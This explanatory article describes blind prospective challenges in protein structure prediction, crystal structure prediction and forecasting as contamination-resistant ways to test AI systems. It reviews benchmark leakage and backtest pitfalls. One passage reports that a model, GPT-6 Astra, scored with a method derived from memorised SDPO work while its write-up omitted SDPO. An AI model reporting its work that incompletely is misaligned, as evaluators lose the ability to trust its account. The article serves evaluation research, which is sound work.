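# Blind prospective challenges as a way to measure AI capabilities

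## What makes a challenge blind, and why AI testing needs it

In a blind prospective challenge, entrants commit to predictions before they can know the outcome, and organisers score the predictions once the outcome is public. Each item to predict is called a target, and may be the shape of a protein, the winner of an election or next month's inflation figure. The method is older than today's AI systems, and it exists because people find it much easier to explain a result they already have than to predict it.

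Three families of these challenges have long records. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, began in 1994 and runs every two years. Entrants predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. A laboratory has determined the shape but not published it, or is about to determine it. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, which keeps a large database of known crystals, began its blind tests of crystal structure prediction in 1999. Entrants predict how copies of a molecule pack together in a solid, starting from a diagram of the molecule. Forecasting tournaments ask people, and lately AI systems, for the probability that stated events will happen, such as a ceasefire by a certain date. Once the outcomes are known, the best scores go to the forecasters whose probabilities came closest to what happened.

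Most tests of AI work differently. A typical benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, often posted online for anyone to use. But a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from a large share of the public internet, and many models also search the web while they work. Test answers, or close copies of them, can therefore reach a model through its training data or its search tools. This is called contamination. A contaminated score reflects both ability and memory, and you can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

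### Contamination in recent tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for about a year and a half as a standard measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model receives a codebase and a description of a bug, edits the code, and succeeds if the edited code passes a set of automated tests. All the problems come from 12 open-source projects, so anyone can read the original human fixes online.

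In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the set, which it had released itself. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is faulty marking. Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved reliably and found material flaws in the checks or the problem description in at least 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set.

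The second reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for 15 turns per problem to find out what they could reproduce from memory. For some problems, all three produced the original repair or exact details of the problem text. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and might have hinted at them, so another model checked the worst cases for hints.

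The two faults make each other worse. One problem's checks require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't specify. A programmer couldn't work out that name through skill alone, but GPT-5.2 recalled it from the release notes of a later version of the software. A pass on a badly specified problem is therefore evidence of memory more than of skill. OpenAI found that models that had seen the problems were more likely to pass, but it did not estimate how many points this added to the leading score, which was then 80.9%.

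A second case shows how quickly a clean test can become contaminated. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI on whether AI systems could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet connection. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

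Before Epoch AI had finished writing this up, two newer models came out that had probably been trained on the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a method derived from a partial copy of SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, though the model had searched the starting code for that term. Owen and Bye attributed most of its score to memory. The other, Fable 5.1, tried to build SDPO and gave up. Neither fully solved the task, so having read the answer did not guarantee being able to implement it. Still, the same task no longer measured invention for these two models. A target is blind only for a particular entrant at a particular date, because a newer model may have been trained on the answer.

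Cutting the internet connection mattered too. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how AI systems with web search answered questions from six public medical test sets. In one older set, searches turned up the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. When the main system had retrieved the answer, its accuracy was above 95% on most of the sets. But the estimated effect on overall scores was at most 4%, assuming that questions with and without leaked answers are equally hard.

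### Three ways to keep an answer out of reach

The first way is to use a withheld outcome, meaning an answer that exists when entries are made but that its holder has not published. Protein and crystal challenges mostly work like this. The organisers know that every target has a definite answer, and they can score as soon as entries close. But the challenge stays blind only if everyone who has the answer keeps it secret. A co-author may show it at a conference, or a patent application may describe it. Less obviously, an entrant may be able to adapt a near copy, such as a published structure very similar to the target. Organisers therefore have to search for near copies as well as for the target itself.

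Organisers do not need to keep the answer secret when it is a future outcome, because no training set or search engine can contain it yet. Entrants may search the web as much as they like until the deadline, so organisers can test an AI system with the tools that people actually use with it. However, an event can be settled and reported before the date on which the organisers formally record it. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from its own question set, in which a report of a race in Monaco carried a date on which the models could still search. Events can also be ambiguous, or so nearly certain that a correct forecast shows little, and organisers have to wait for the outcome.

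The third way is to run an experiment after entries close to produce the answer. This is also a future outcome, but the organisers choose what to measure. In CACHE, a series of drug-discovery challenges, entrants nominate molecules that they expect to bind to a given protein, and the organisers then obtain and test them. The measurements can't leak before entries close because they haven't been made yet. The organisers can also pick targets on which entrants are likely to disagree, and repeat a measurement to learn its error. However, experiments cost money and some fail. A laboratory may also have earlier pilot data on file, which could leak. Experimenters who can see the entries may unintentionally read an unclear result in favour of one of them, so it is safer if they don't know who predicted what.

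### Private tests, fresh exams and backtests

Other kinds of test also try to keep answers away from a model, and most of them are faster.

| Kind of test | Where the answer is at test time | Wait for a score | Use on later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld outcome | With a laboratory or the organisers | Until entries close | Not once the answer is public |
| Future event | Nowhere | Until the event | Not once the answer is public |
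| Later experiment | Nowhere | Until the experiment is done | Not once the answer is public |
| Private test set | With its owner | Short | Yes, while it stays secret |
| Fresh exam | With its authors | Short | Only until models train on it |
| Backtest | On the public record | Short | Only if their training data ends early enough |

A private test set is an ordinary benchmark whose owner does not publish it. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, and describes the approach as expensive but increasingly necessary. Outsiders have to trust the owner, because they cannot check for faulty marking like that found in SWE-bench Verified. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer also receives the questions every time and could work out the answers. Even without doing so, a developer who learns the score of every version can keep choosing the one that does best,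 until the scores reflect that selection rather than ability.

A new exam, such as this year's mathematics olympiad paper, can't have been in the training data of a model finished before the examiners wrote the exam. For a few weeks, it is about as good as a blind challenge. But new problems often resemble old ones, and examiners set problems they can already solve, while a blind challenge can include questions whose answers nobody knows.

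### Why backtests leak

In a backtest, a model forecasts past events as if they had not happened yet. The tester takes questions with known answers, chooses a model whose training cutoff (the date its training data ends) is before those answers came out, and restricts its search tool to earlier pages. The tester can then score hundreds of questions without waiting for anything to happen. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call live questions the gold standard and describe several ways backtests fall short.

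One problem is that the choice of questions can give away the answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, because its answer is now known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if the answer was no. A model that knows the year of the test can work this out. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early and needed no forecasting, and that at least 10% of another set were trivial to answer given when they resolved. Testers can avoid this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the date of the test, but this leaves fewer questions.

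Training cutoffs are also imprecise. Developers publish them to tell users how current a model's knowledge is, not as a guarantee for testers. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the drop came in September 2023, although the company had declared a cutoff in mid-2024. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, against a declared cutoff of January 2025. In these cases solid knowledge ended before the declared date, which does not harm a backtest. But the method finds the point where most knowledge stops, and a model could still know some later news. Paleka and colleagues give a possible example. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the right date for a meeting between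 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November, once the prompt told it that its cutoff was November. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or counting from the model's release date.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on nine models with 477 questions. Without it, the models did much better on questions from before their training cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction closed 48% of that gap. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have revealed the problem. For models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the reasoning passed a check for references to later events, yet these models had the larger remaining gap. Some of the gap could come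 from the later questions being harder, so the paper also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1's cutoff came before that quarter, while DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ran to about the end of it. The comparison used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. Difficulty cannot explain this difference, because the questions were the same and the two models were about equally good on questions that neither could have seen. However, part of DeepSeek-V3.2's lead may come from training data about the run-up to the events rather than about their outcomes.

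Search tools leak answers more visibly. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran searches for about 390 past forecasting questions with the search engine's date filter set to the day each question opened. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had an old publication date but their owners had kept updating them, such as a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 and ran through 2023. One article from 2016 gave nothing away itself, but its page also listed related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. Other pages carried wrong dates. A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 that includes no war shows that there was none by 2024.

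El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaks on scores by giving a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than answering 50% to every question and no better than with no pages. With pages that stated the answer or strongly hinted at it, the score improved to 0.108. Leaks would improve the score on a whole backtest by less, because all 93 questions had a known leak and the model was given only leaky pages in the leaky condition.

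Testers can filter pages by content as well as by date. In a comparison by Ma and colleagues, four models answered 300 questions twice, once with only a date limit on their searches and once with a second model also removing any result that seemed to contain information from after that date. Scores with the date limit alone were 12.65 to 16.35 points higher on a 100-point scale. The best and worst of the 27 model set-ups in their main test were only 11 points apart, so a loose filter could matter more than the choice of model. Leakage accounts for only part of the difference, because the filter removed more than half of the results, including legitimate ones such as schedules of upcoming events. In the main test, 1.37% of a sample of 10,000 results that passed the filter still reported later facts.

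Even a small leak can make a model look much better at forecasting than it is. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction *w* of the way to the truth. If the forecast would have had a squared error of *b* without the leak, the leak lowers the error by *b* × *w*(2 − *w*). Suppose a model would have given 30% to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.49. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, cuts the error by three quarters, to about 0.12. The formula also implies that leaks lower the error most on questions with surprising outcomes, which are the ones that should separate good forecasters from the rest. Zhang and Stadie then trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents stated how events had turned out. One such document per question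 lowered the Brier score (the average squared error) by about 0.01, and 64 lowered it by 0.063. On the hardest questions, they found less inflation than the formula predicted.

Testers usually check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They ran a version of it on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still showed the pattern that testers take for leakage. This happens because a model's training data is more informative about the weeks just after its cutoff than about the following year, so its scores decline over time even if nothing has leaked. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate this decline from leakage. Testers also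 need outside evidence, such as forecasts that related models made live. Using that comparison, Zhang and Stadie found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. A separate analysis of five models found no significant leakage, but it could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1.

A carefully filtered backtest may well still be good enough for deciding which of two versions of a system to develop further. Live questions also have a drawback, as Ma and colleagues point out. Each can be used only once, so a change in scores between rounds may come from the questions and not from the models. But a claim that an AI system forecasts as well as experts should rest on outcomes that no one could have looked up, because leaks of the sizes measured here could change whether the system appears to match them.

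### The procedure, from finding outcomes to scoring

Challenges on proteins, crystals and world events differ a good deal in how they run, but the order of work is much the same.

1. Find outcomes that are not public. The organisers ask laboratories for unpublished results, write questions about coming events or plan experiments. They also search for anything already published that gives an answer away.
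2. Fix the rules. These cover who may enter, the deadline, the scoring formula and what happens to a target that leaks or fails. They also name the evidence that will settle each outcome, since the decision on what the outcome was, called its resolution, is where disputes tend to arise. Rules that organisers write after seeing entries can favour someone, even by accident.
3. Publish the targets to all entrants at the same time, with whatever background information they may use. The baseline, meaning the reference performance for comparison (an older method, say, or a panel of expert forecasters), should face the same targets under the same deadline.
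4. Collect dated entries. For an AI system the record should include the exact version of the model and its scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it search, tools, repeated attempts and a way to combine answers. Without that record no one can say later what it was that scored well.
5. Close. No one changes an entry after this point. Holders of withheld outcomes must keep them secret until now, and planned experiments can begin.
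6. Reveal the outcomes, together with the entries, so that others can check the results.
7. Score every entry on every target under the published rules. That includes the targets on which everyone did badly, and the ones that an entrant skipped.

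## Running a blind test on unpublished protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in about 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape on which the protein's function depends, and the protein's structure is the position of every atom in that shape. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, explain that the order of the amino acids fully determines the structure, but for decades nobody could reliably predict the structure from that order. Laboratories therefore measure structures. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it and work out the structure from the pattern of scattered beams. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies of the protein, image them with electrons and combine the images. A less common method, nuclear magnetic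 resonance (NMR), uses magnetic fields and radio waves to find which atoms lie close together. Measuring a structure can take years. The researchers then deposit the atoms' coordinates in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and CASP chooses its targets before the archive releases their structures.

### From a laboratory's offer to the conference

A laboratory can offer a target by web form or email, or by ticking a box when it deposits the structure. If it ticks the box, the archive withholds the structure, currently for eight weeks. Under CASP's *Target Submission Instructions*, the laboratory must be able to keep its result private for at least four weeks. It cannot reveal the structure in preprints, conference abstracts or pictures on a website until predictions close. The organisers decide within three days whether to use the target. They need the coordinates by the start of September,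 and will keep them confidential for longer if the laboratory wishes. In return, CASP invites the laboratory to co-author papers in the journal issue on the round.

One target of CASP17, the 2026 round, was a complex (two or more molecules bound together) of the human protein METTL16 and an RNA molecule called MALAT1. RNA is a chemical relative of DNA. The dates below come from CASP's *Target List* and from *Round 65* by CAPRI, a sister project that tests predictions of how proteins bind to other molecules.

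| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Organisers release the sequences as target M1435, without saying how many copies of each chain the complex has |
| 19 July | Deadline for servers |
| 30 July | Deadline for human groups at 9:00 Pacific time; at 9:30 organisers re-release the target as M2435, with the copy numbers (one each of three chains) |
| 3 August | Second deadline for servers |
| 13 August | Second deadline for human groups |
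| 13–16 August | Entrants estimate how accurate the submitted models are |
| 14–18 August | In CAPRI's scoring round, entrants pick the best models from an anonymised pool |
| Start of September | Coordinates due from the laboratory |
| 30 November | Conference opens in Rome |

In CASP, a server is a program that receives a sequence and returns a prediction without human help. Some targets go only to servers. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, servers usually get 72 hours and human groups two weeks, which gives the human groups time to read about the protein, try several programs and use their own judgement. The separate deadlines let the organisers see how much this work improves the predictions. For much of CASP's history it helped a good deal, but in 2024 a server got the best scores on single proteins.

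Each team may submit up to five models of a target and marks one as its first choice. Without a limit, a team could submit thousands of guesses and take credit for the luckiest. Even with five, the ranking depends on which models assessors count. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that in the 2024 round, two groups of methods, MULTICOM and Kiharalab, ranked highest when assessors counted each team's best model. Their lead shrank when assessors counted only first choices, because they were not especially good at picking their own best model. Someone using a prediction has to pick one without knowing the answer, so the first-choice ranking is closer to real use.

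Organisers sometimes have to cancel targets. On 4 June 2026 they released M1370, a complex of RNA and a viral protein, and they cancelled it the next day because another research group's structure had become public. The laboratory that offered the target could not have prevented this by keeping its own result secret. The organisers cancelled a second target, R2453, on 30 August, two weeks after its deadline, because they had released the wrong sequence.

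Once the predictions are in, CASP's Prediction Center at the University of California, Davis, calculates standard scores, and independent assessors interpret them. CASP does not let assessors compete in the part of the experiment they judge, because they work with structures that are still secret and could copy the answers. Assessors may also add new measures they think appropriate, and one with an entry of their own could easily come to prefer a measure on which that entry did well, perhaps without noticing. As a further check, the organisers score the results by the previous round's criteria where they can, and CAPRI's team separately evaluates many of the complexes. Entrants may not contact the assessors directly.

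The bar does not cover everyone with a role in CASP. John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who helped create AlphaFold, is on the scientific advisory board for 2026. Good advisers who have never competed would be hard to find in a small field, and it matters much more that the people who score the entries have not submitted any themselves.

Teams also have to describe their methods in a published abstract. If a team doesn't, it gets no recognition from the assessors and can't give a talk at the conference, where assessors, predictors and the laboratories that supplied the targets discuss the results.

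### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold. According to CASP, that was the first round in which entrants correctly predicted the fold, or overall path of the chain, for most proteins. AlphaFold led on the hardest targets. DeepMind later reported that AlphaFold had produced good models for 24 of 43 hard protein segments, compared with 14 for the next best group. It counted a model as good if it scored at least 0.7 on a measure of overall shape that runs from 0 to 1.

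Two years later AlphaFold2, a redesigned program, won by far more. Its median score was 92.4 on GDT_TS, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a predicted protein backbone matches the experimental one. Lupas and colleagues put that score in the range of experimental structures. Even on the hardest targets AlphaFold2 usually scored above 80, which means most details of the structure were right. The next best models of those targets scored below 60, which means the overall shape was roughly right. There were around 100 other teams, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, which quoted CASP co-founder John Moult as saying that "in some sense the problem is solved."

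DeepMind had trained AlphaFold2 on about 170,000 proteins from the public archive, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020). Its rivals could use the same archive. The archive did not contain the targets' structures, so AlphaFold2 could not have recalled them from training, although similar known structures can help a predictor.

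### The suspicion of cheating

Before the organisers announced anything, they had to consider whether AlphaFold2's results came from cheating. Assessors knew the entrants only by number, and AlphaFold2 was group 427. Lupas and colleagues recall that at an online meeting in August 2020, the assessor Nick Grishin said this group was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". The worry was reasonable because dozens of laboratories held the answers, and an entrant who had obtained coordinates could have altered them slightly and submitted them as a prediction.

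Andrei Lupas, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology in Tübingen, had a protein that could help settle the matter. The protein, which became target T1100, was a receptor from the cell membrane of an archaeon, a kind of single-celled organism. His group had grown crystals of it and collected X-ray data, but had failed for ten years to work out its structure from the data.

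Lupas's group faced a standard problem in crystallography. A detector records how strong each scattered X-ray beam is but not its phase, the point its wave has reached in its cycle, and researchers need both to calculate where the atoms are. One solution is molecular replacement, in which researchers take a model that they expect to resemble the protein, calculate phases from it, combine them with the measured strengths, and test whether the result fits the data. The model must already be close to the true structure. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, a review of later tests of the program, the typical error in atom positions usually has to be below about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. The group had no model that good until AlphaFold2's entry arrived, which they used to solve the structure.

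A leaked structure could not explain this, because neither the Tübingen group nor anyone else had solved the structure. Leaked X-ray data would probably not have been enough either, since specialists had failed for a decade to solve the structure from the same data. The data also provided an independent check on the prediction, because a badly wrong model would not have fit them.

A structure solved with the help of a prediction can be biased towards it, and crystallographers watch for this. But AlphaFold2's model of T1100 scored only about 80 against the final structure, which had clearly been changed in places to fit the measurements. The next best groups scored about 55.

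The check ruled out cheating on only one target. It showed that AlphaFold2 could predict a hard structure that nobody had solved, so cheating wasn't needed to explain its other results, though it remained possible. In *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, McCoy and colleagues (2022) used AlphaFold2's models and X-ray data to solve 31 of 34 structures for other targets in the round. That is good evidence that the models were accurate, but not that they were blind, because laboratories already had most of those answers. The 2022 round provided better evidence against cheating. DeepMind had published the program by then, and other people ran it on new targets. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) found no single stand-out group on single proteins, and most of the best-scoring groups used AlphaFold2 in some way. Outsiders would not have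 done so well with it if its 2020 scores had come from stolen coordinates.

Organisers of other challenges could copy the Lupas check fairly easily by mixing one or two targets whose answers nobody has when entries close in with the withheld ones. If an entrant does much worse on these than on equally hard withheld targets, information about the withheld targets may have leaked. With so few targets, though, a poor result could also be bad luck.

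### What entrants could predict in 2024

Scores for single proteins had levelled off close to the limit of experimental accuracy, and CASP had by now turned most of its attention to harder problems. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) gives an overview of the 2024 round, CASP16. In that round, 110 research groups from 22 countries used about 200 methods and sent in over 128,000 submissions for 101 targets, which 56 experimental groups had supplied. Most of the methods included some version of AlphaFold. The organisers also ran plain versions of AlphaFold as a baseline to measure how much each group's additional work helped. On proteins and their complexes, that work usually improved the results slightly.

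The protein complexes category had 40 targets. Its main measure combines the share of predicted contacts between chains that are correct with the share of real contacts that the model includes, and a perfect model scores 1. The best entries for each target averaged about 0.8. Scores had risen steeply in 2022, when entrants first applied AlphaFold's methods to complexes, but rose only slightly in 2024, when the targets may also have been a little easier. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think experimental accuracy is probably higher than 0.8, but they have no measurement of that limit, so it is hard to say how much room for improvement is left.

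The organisers also tested whether a lack of computing power was holding some groups back. A team called MassiveFold gave every entrant about 8,000 ready-made models for many of the targets. Some of the weaker groups improved by using them, but in general the models did not bring predictions closer to the experimental structures.

Complexes of antibodies with the molecules they bind were much harder. An antibody is an immune-system protein that binds to a particular target, such as part of a virus, and many modern drugs are antibodies. AlphaFold relies partly on evolutionary evidence. When two proteins have interacted for millions of years, a change in one tends to go with a change in the other, and these paired changes suggest where the two touch. An antibody and its target have no such shared history. One group, kozakovvajda, did impressively for this category, but scores were still poor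 on three of the eight complexes. The group combined AlphaFold with an older, physics-based method of fitting molecules together and generated many candidate structures. Its results don't show how much the older method contributed, and eight complexes are too few to estimate the success rate reliably.

Almost all submissions for the 42 RNA targets were inaccurate unless entrants could copy from the known structure of a related molecule. The best deep learning methods (which, like AlphaFold, use large neural networks that learn from examples) did no better than traditional ones. Entrants correctly predicted most of the standard base pairs, which hold RNA's double-helical stretches together, but did very poorly on the irregular pairs that help give a molecule its particular shape. For one typical target, the closest model had none of the six irregular pairs that the experiment found. There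 were probably too few examples to learn from, since laboratories have solved far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. CASP's organisers point out that the results on these unpublished targets did not support earlier claims that deep learning had solved the problem of nucleic acid structures (RNA and DNA).

In the category of drug-like molecules, entrants predicted how small molecules bind to a protein. The drug companies Roche and Idorsia supplied unpublished results from their own research. AlphaFold3, which the organisers ran as a control, comfortably beat every group that entered, with a median error of just over 1 ångström. Researchers usually count a prediction within 2.5 ångströms as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that chemists deciding what to make next would accept that much error. They suggest 1 ångström, a standard that about half of AlphaFold3's predictions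 met. The test makes the methods look better than they are, because known structures already covered the proteins, as well as fragments of many of the small molecules, and 189 of the 228 complexes involved the same protein, autotaxin.

Entrants also had to rank the molecules by how strongly they bind, which is often what a drug developer most wants to know. The rankings were poor, with an agreement with experiment of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In a second round, the organisers gave entrants the experimental structures and the rankings did not improve, so errors in the predicted structures were not the main obstacle.

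Finally, some proteins and RNA molecules switch between several shapes. The assessors counted five of the ten such targets as partial successes. Entrants accurately predicted an unpublished shape for only one of the ten, and even then a related structure was already known.

### The 2026 round

The organisers designed CASP17 around these failures. Its categories were:

- immune complexes, such as antibodies with their targets
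- proteins with drug-like molecules
- RNA, DNA and their complexes
- molecules with several shapes
- difficult proteins and complexes, including very large ones and those with few known relatives
- estimates of a model's accuracy.

In its request for targets, CASP advised laboratories that a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold3 can produce a high-quality model of it. This keeps the test informative, but AlphaFold3 will do worse on targets chosen because it struggles with them than on an ordinary sample of proteins. Another method may look better by comparison than it would in everyday use, because nobody removed the targets that it finds easy. Average scores from 2026 also can't be compared directly with those from earlier rounds. The organisers acknowledge that the narrower focus makes good targets harder to find.

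RNA targets had a shorter window because laboratories can determine some of these structures quickly. The first RNA target opened on 27 April and closed two days later.

As with M1435, the organisers released all protein targets without saying how many copies of each chain they contained. Earlier rounds had always given the copy numbers for complexes, until CASP16 tried withholding them at first. A researcher who has only a sequence often doesn't know whether the protein works alone, in pairs or in a ring of six, so a test that provides the number is easier than real work. In 2024 many groups could find the right number for about 70% of targets, usually by looking at related complexes. Running two stages lets assessors separate errors in counting the chains from errors in arranging them, because a team that does badly at first and well later can arrange the chains but could not work out how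 many there were. The first stage has to close before the numbers come out, so the first deadline for M1435 fell half an hour before its re-release.

By early June, CASP had registered 269 groups, 74 of them servers, and had received nearly 26,000 submissions, with almost two months of new targets still to come.

CASP scheduled the assessment results for the day before the conference. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first on single proteins, copy numbers, immune complexes and protein complexes overall, and first among servers on complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side, then scores the candidate structures and selects among them. That fits a pattern from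 2024, when at least one group had an accurate model for almost every drug-like molecule, but most individual methods failed often.

The supercomputer centre itself reported the news, and it gave rankings rather than accuracy scores. Rankings in CASP are relative. For complexes in 2024, CASP's *Multimer Predictions Analysis* ranked groups by adding up how far each one was above or below the average group on six measures. Under a formula like that, a team can come first on immune complexes and still get many of them wrong.

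## Running a blind test on unpublished crystal structures

The molecules in crystal structure tests are much smaller than proteins. Entrants get a flat drawing of which atoms bond to which, and from it they predict how the molecules pack together in the crystal. A crystal repeats one small block in every direction, so a full answer gives the size and shape of the block and the position of every atom in it. Parts of a molecule can often rotate around the bonds that join them, and each rotatable bond adds to the number of shapes the molecule could take in the crystal.

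Most methods first generate many possible packings, sometimes millions, then rank them by estimated energy, because a packing with lower energy is usually more stable.

### Polymorphs

Many molecules can pack into more than one crystal structure, and chemists call these structures polymorphs. Which polymorph a medicine contains can matter a great deal. *7th Crystal Structure Prediction Blind Test brings new challenges for computational chemists*, from the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), gives the example of the HIV drug ritonavir. Its maker had to pull it from the market in 1998 because a second polymorph had appeared that was less effective because it dissolved less well. Drug companies now use predictions to look for polymorphs they have not yet seen in the laboratory.

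Polymorphs of one compound usually differ in energy by only 1 to 2 kilojoules per mole, while breaking a carbon-carbon bond takes about 350. Standard quantum-mechanical methods have an error of about 3 kilojoules per mole, so even a good calculation can rank the wrong crystal packing as the most stable.

The packing that really has the lowest energy may also never appear in the laboratory, because a less stable crystal can start growing sooner and persist. Many calculations ignore temperature, which can change which polymorph is most stable. One target of the seventh test has a polymorph that is more stable at 5 °C and another that is more stable at 20 °C. Solvent trapped in a crystal can also hold open a packing that would not otherwise last.

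### The seventh test, step by step

The seventh test ran from October 2020 to September 2022, with 28 groups from 14 countries. *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* (Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the CCDC chose its targets. The organisers needed to know what entrants would find difficult but couldn't show them the targets, so they sent experienced entrants drawings of molecules with published structures and asked how hard each structure would be to predict. They then asked university and company laboratories for similar unpublished structures and picked seven systems in consultation with an outside referee.

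Some entrants sell predictions to drug companies, and some targets may have come from their customers. The Genentech scientists who supplied one target declared that there had been no private communication about the molecules. Organisers have to rely on declarations like this, as CASP does when a laboratory promises to keep a structure secret.

On 27 October 2020 the CCDC sent out the drawings, along with the number of known polymorphs for three of the targets. It did not give the number of independent molecules in the crystal, meaning those that are not symmetry copies of one another. Earlier tests had supplied that number, but a chemist with a new compound wouldn't know it. Groups had a year to submit up to 1,500 structures per target and could skip any target. One target was due earlier, in June 2021, because of a related patent application. During the year, laboratories searched for further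 polymorphs of three targets that nobody had screened thoroughly.

The ranking phase began in December 2021. The organisers gave each group lists of 100 or 500 structures for five of the targets, and the groups had six months to rank the structures by how likely each was to occur. New groups could join at this stage, and 22 groups took part in all. The organisers filled the lists with structures that entrants had generated in the first phase. For the correct answer, they used an entrant's closest match rather than the laboratory's own structure. They also relabelled the atoms and shifted every structure slightly so that no group could recognise its own work.

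The disguise worsened the results of two groups that worked together. They noticed that many of the molecules had unusually high energies, assumed that the organisers had deformed the crystals, and changed them substantially before ranking them.

Two of the organisers had competed in the first phase. They joined the analysis only after all the results had gone out to participants. CASP would not have let them assess a part of the experiment they had entered.

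### Results target by target

The CCDC has numbered its targets consecutively since the first test. In this table, a group "found" a structure if a match appeared anywhere in its list of up to 1,500 structures.

| Target | Compound | Groups that tried | Groups that found each known structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXVII | Molecule with silicon and iodine, for electronics | 14 | 6 |
| XXVIII | Copper compound, for optics | 8 | 5 (not blind) |
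| XXIX | Small, nearly rigid molecule, with powder data | 19 | 1 |
| XXX | Crystals of cannabinol with a second compound | 13 | 2 for the 2:1 mixture, 3 for the 1:1 mixture |
| XXXI | Agricultural chemical | 17 | 10 for Form A, 9 for Form B, none for Form C |
| XXXII | Drug candidate | 13 | 3 for Form A (one match doubtful), 2 for Form B |
| XXXIII | Salt of the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole | 14 | 5 for Form A, 4 for Form B |

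The copper compound stopped being a blind target when an unconnected research group published its structure during the test. The organisers told everyone, and some groups stopped working on it. One of the five groups that found the structure had used the published shape of the molecule, because its method routinely uses the CCDC's database.

A crystal structure much like target XXVII, with bromine in place of iodine and very similar packing, had been public since 2005. Two groups took the molecule's shape from it, but only one of them found the target structure.

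Groups did best on the agricultural chemical, which has three rotatable bonds. The one form they all missed has open channels that probably held solvent, and the organisers had not expected anyone to find it. The drug candidate, which has eleven rotatable bonds, was much harder. Its Form B contains two independent molecules, and only seven of the 13 groups looked for packings with more than one independent molecule.

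CCDC's *Conclusions of the 7th Crystal Structure Prediction Blind Test* reports that each compound was successfully predicted by at least one group. This result depended heavily on two commercial teams. A team led by Marcus Neumann, who owns the German software company Avant-garde Materials Simulation, found structures for all seven compounds, and a team from XtalPi found them for all but XXIX. Without these two teams, the only match for the drug candidate would have been the doubtful one. The test therefore showed what the best available methods could do when experts used them, but a chemist who picked one of the other methods would often have missed the answer.

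### The powder exercise

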